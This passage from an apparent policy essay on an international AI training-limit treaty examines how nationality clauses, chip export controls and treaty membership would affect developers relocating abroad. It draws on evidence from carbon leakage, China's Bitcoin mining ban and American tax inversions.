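American taxes on citizens overseas give some people a reason to renounce their nationality. Renunciations rose after Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring foreign banks to report their American customers. The Treasury listed about 5,400 people in 2016, and 6,700 in 2020, as having given up citizenship or long-term residence. The State Department usually estimated that nine million Americans lived abroad, so fewer than one in a thousand renounced in either year. An engineer who faced prison for her work would have a much stronger reason than most of those taxpayers, but she would have to find another nationality and might lose the right to live near her family.

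Under Chinese law, a citizen who settles abroad and acquires a foreign nationality loses Chinese nationality automatically. China's nationality clause would therefore stop covering a Chinese engineer who settled in Singapore and became a citizen there, even if she never renounced her Chinese nationality. An American who did the same would normally stay American until she gave up her citizenship.

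Renouncing nationality does not erase an offence already committed. A statute could also cover former nationals for a few years. American tax law did this between 1966 and 2008 for some people who had left to avoid tax, and continued to tax them on certain American income for ten years. International law gives much less support to applying criminal law to someone who is no longer a national and acts entirely abroad. Her former country could more safely refuse her a visa and bar her new employer's models.

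### What the industry says

Developers have warned for years that strict rules would drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several European offices. His threat was to leave the European market, which a company can do without moving its training runs.

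A clearer warning about relocation came in 2024, when OpenAI wrote that a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. The governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a lighter law on transparency, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence about a treaty limit, since the law requires companies to publish information and does not forbid them to train models.

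Some warnings are about losing national advantage rather than about relocation. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) objected to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act because China would keep developing advanced AI if the United States stopped. That could happen even if no American company moved abroad. The objection is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against a treaty that China has joined.

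Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that any lead is short-lived, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.

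These arguments fit rules on how to build a product better than a limit on building it at all. A carmaker can meet an emissions standard by designing a cleaner engine, but a developer at the treaty's limit can only improve its methods and cannot lawfully carry out a larger training run. Abiri's point about short leads also raises a problem for a treaty, because if a rival can catch up within about a year, a group of emigrants with enough chips might be able to as well.

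### Evidence from carbon, Bitcoin and tax

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy called carbon leakage, in which factories may move abroad if one country makes pollution expensive. In a 2014 review of 25 modelling studies, Branger and Quirion found that leakage was typically 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, meaning that emissions elsewhere rose by about 14 tonnes for every 100 tonnes the regulating countries cut. With a charge on the carbon content of imports, the mean fell to 6%. A market clause in an AI treaty would work somewhat like that charge, because it would remove part of the gain from producing abroad.

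Those figures come from models. Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found small effects:

- Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.
- Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had moved emissions out of Europe.
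- Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals affected by tighter clean air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

Hanna's result is the most relevant to AI subsidiaries because the companies in the study stayed American while expanding abroad. The rule applied only on American soil, so it did not cover that expansion.

The leakage from a training limit could be much larger. The EU's carbon price was low for much of the period, and exposed industries received free permits, whereas a developer facing a ban cannot pay to continue at home. Cement is also expensive to ship, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy abroad in minutes.

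China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer test of how quickly computation can move. Mining uses specialised computers that compete to add entries to Bitcoin's ledger and earn new coins. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% to zero between May and July, while the American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. Global mining capacity recovered within the year. By January 2022, China's measured share was back at about 21%, because some miners had continued in secret or returned.

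The ban was territorial, and many owners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or North America and kept mining. Moving an AI cluster is harder, because its chips need fast connections to each other and far better cooling, but a developer that rents computing power does not have to move any machines. The Bitcoin figures are probably the best warning of what could happen if a training limit applied only within A's territory.

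American tax inversions show how companies respond when a law applies to them wherever they operate. In an inversion, an American company becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent, usually to reduce its tax. The Congressional Budget Office counted about 60 inversions between 1983 and 2015. In the companies it studied, tax fell from 29% of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18% in the second year after it. Few companies inverted, given that thousands could have tried to make that saving, though some of those that did were very large.

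Congress responded in 2004 with a law that taxes the new foreign parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it and the group has no substantial business in the parent's country. The law applied to inversions completed after 4 March 2003, more than a year before it passed, so companies could not escape it by rushing to invert while Congress was considering it.

Some companies then found another way, by merging with foreign firms large enough to bring the old shareholders' stake below 80%. The medical device maker Medtronic became Irish in 2015 by buying the Irish company Covidien, but kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. The Treasury tightened the rules again in April 2016, and two days later Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with the Irish company Allergan. Inversions became rare after that, partly because the United States cut its corporate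 tax rate from 35% to 21% at the end of 2017.

An AI statute could use the same technique and still treat a developer as A's company if the developer moves its seat but keeps largely the same owners. It could also determine which companies it covers by their status on a date before parliament passes the law. That would not punish past conduct, because the offence would still be a later training run. C could object that A was claiming a foreign company, much as European governments objected when the United States applied its sanctions to subsidiaries.

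A move like Medtronic's would not free an AI developer from a clause that covers companies "incorporated or managed" in A. The developer would also have to move its management, which costs far more than changing its registration. The inversion figures therefore probably overstate how many companies would move for a given gain. But a ban on a developer's main product could threaten much more of its value than a higher tax bill would.

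### From moving computation to moving companies

Nationality rules would probably reduce offshoring but lead the developers that still left to move their whole company, not just the computation. As an invented example, suppose ten developers in country A could each earn $100 million from a forbidden run, and an eleventh could earn $1 billion. Running the computation abroad costs $5 million, while moving the company costs $500 million. If A's law covers only runs on its own soil, all eleven train abroad. If it covers A's companies wherever they train, ten give up the run and the eleventh moves its company abroad.

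That is ten fewer forbidden runs, but A is in a worse position with the eleventh developer. Under a territorial law, that developer would have kept its head office, records and directors in A. Once the whole company has moved, A loses all of these, along with the jobs and taxes. The company most willing to leave is also the one that expects the most from the forbidden model, which may be the most capable and dangerous of the eleven.

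Covering individuals makes such a move harder. A company that moves to C still needs its researchers, and those who are citizens of A would commit an offence by working on the training run. They would have to resign, renounce their nationality or accept that they would risk prosecution if they returned to A. If A's law covered only companies, the whole staff could move with the company and continue the work lawfully.

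The strength of this effect depends on the nationalities of the staff. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo studied leading AI researchers at American institutions and found that 37% had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. The country of a first degree is an imperfect sign of nationality, but an American clause limited to citizens would probably miss more than half of these researchers if they left the country. Matching American and Chinese clauses might cover about three quarters.

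A state that applied these rules alone could lose valuable companies. If Britain adopted the limit and the United States did not, a British developer could move to the United States, which has more investors, more chips and many of the developer's future customers. The clause on nationals would still bind the developer's British staff, but prosecuting them for work that is lawful in California would be politically difficult. A small group of states might start with reporting duties and rules on sales, and apply the full ban to their companies abroad only once enough other states had joined.

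### How chip controls and membership change the choice

Chip controls can make moving abroad much less useful to a company. American rules already depend partly on who the customer is, and exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026)). Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips in Malaysia could rent them there.

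The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in these countries or to their subsidiaries. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), foreign data centres with such customers must also identify their end users. Morrison Foerster explains that centres already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

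The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 38 days, and in a year they could perform more than nine times as many operations. Because a capacity threshold limits how fast a customer can train but not the total size of a training run, a treaty rule would also need to count total operations.

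A treaty could use the same headquarters test against developers that leave. If all parties refused to sell or rent chips to companies headquartered outside the treaty, a developer that moved its headquarters to C would lose its suppliers. Moving would then be almost pointless for a developer planning a very large training run. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project for which they had information, and Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Chinese chips could replace only a small part of this supply for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

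Smaller runs would be much harder to prevent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A run at the MIRI limit needs only 1,000 H100s. Emigrants with a few million dollars could plausibly find that many in a non-party state, perhaps among chips that arrived before the controls. The nationality clause matters most for these emigrants, although it is hard to enforce.

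The more states join the treaty, the fewer places training runs could move to. If only the United States and China joined, the parties' territory would contain about 82% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI has counted since 2022, and American companies would run a good part of the rest. Each new member would then remove a possible host and add another state that could extradite an engineer. But a wealthy non-party with spare electricity would also gain more by staying out, because developers would have few other places to train. To persuade it to join, the parties would have to make membership worth more to it than the business it would lose.
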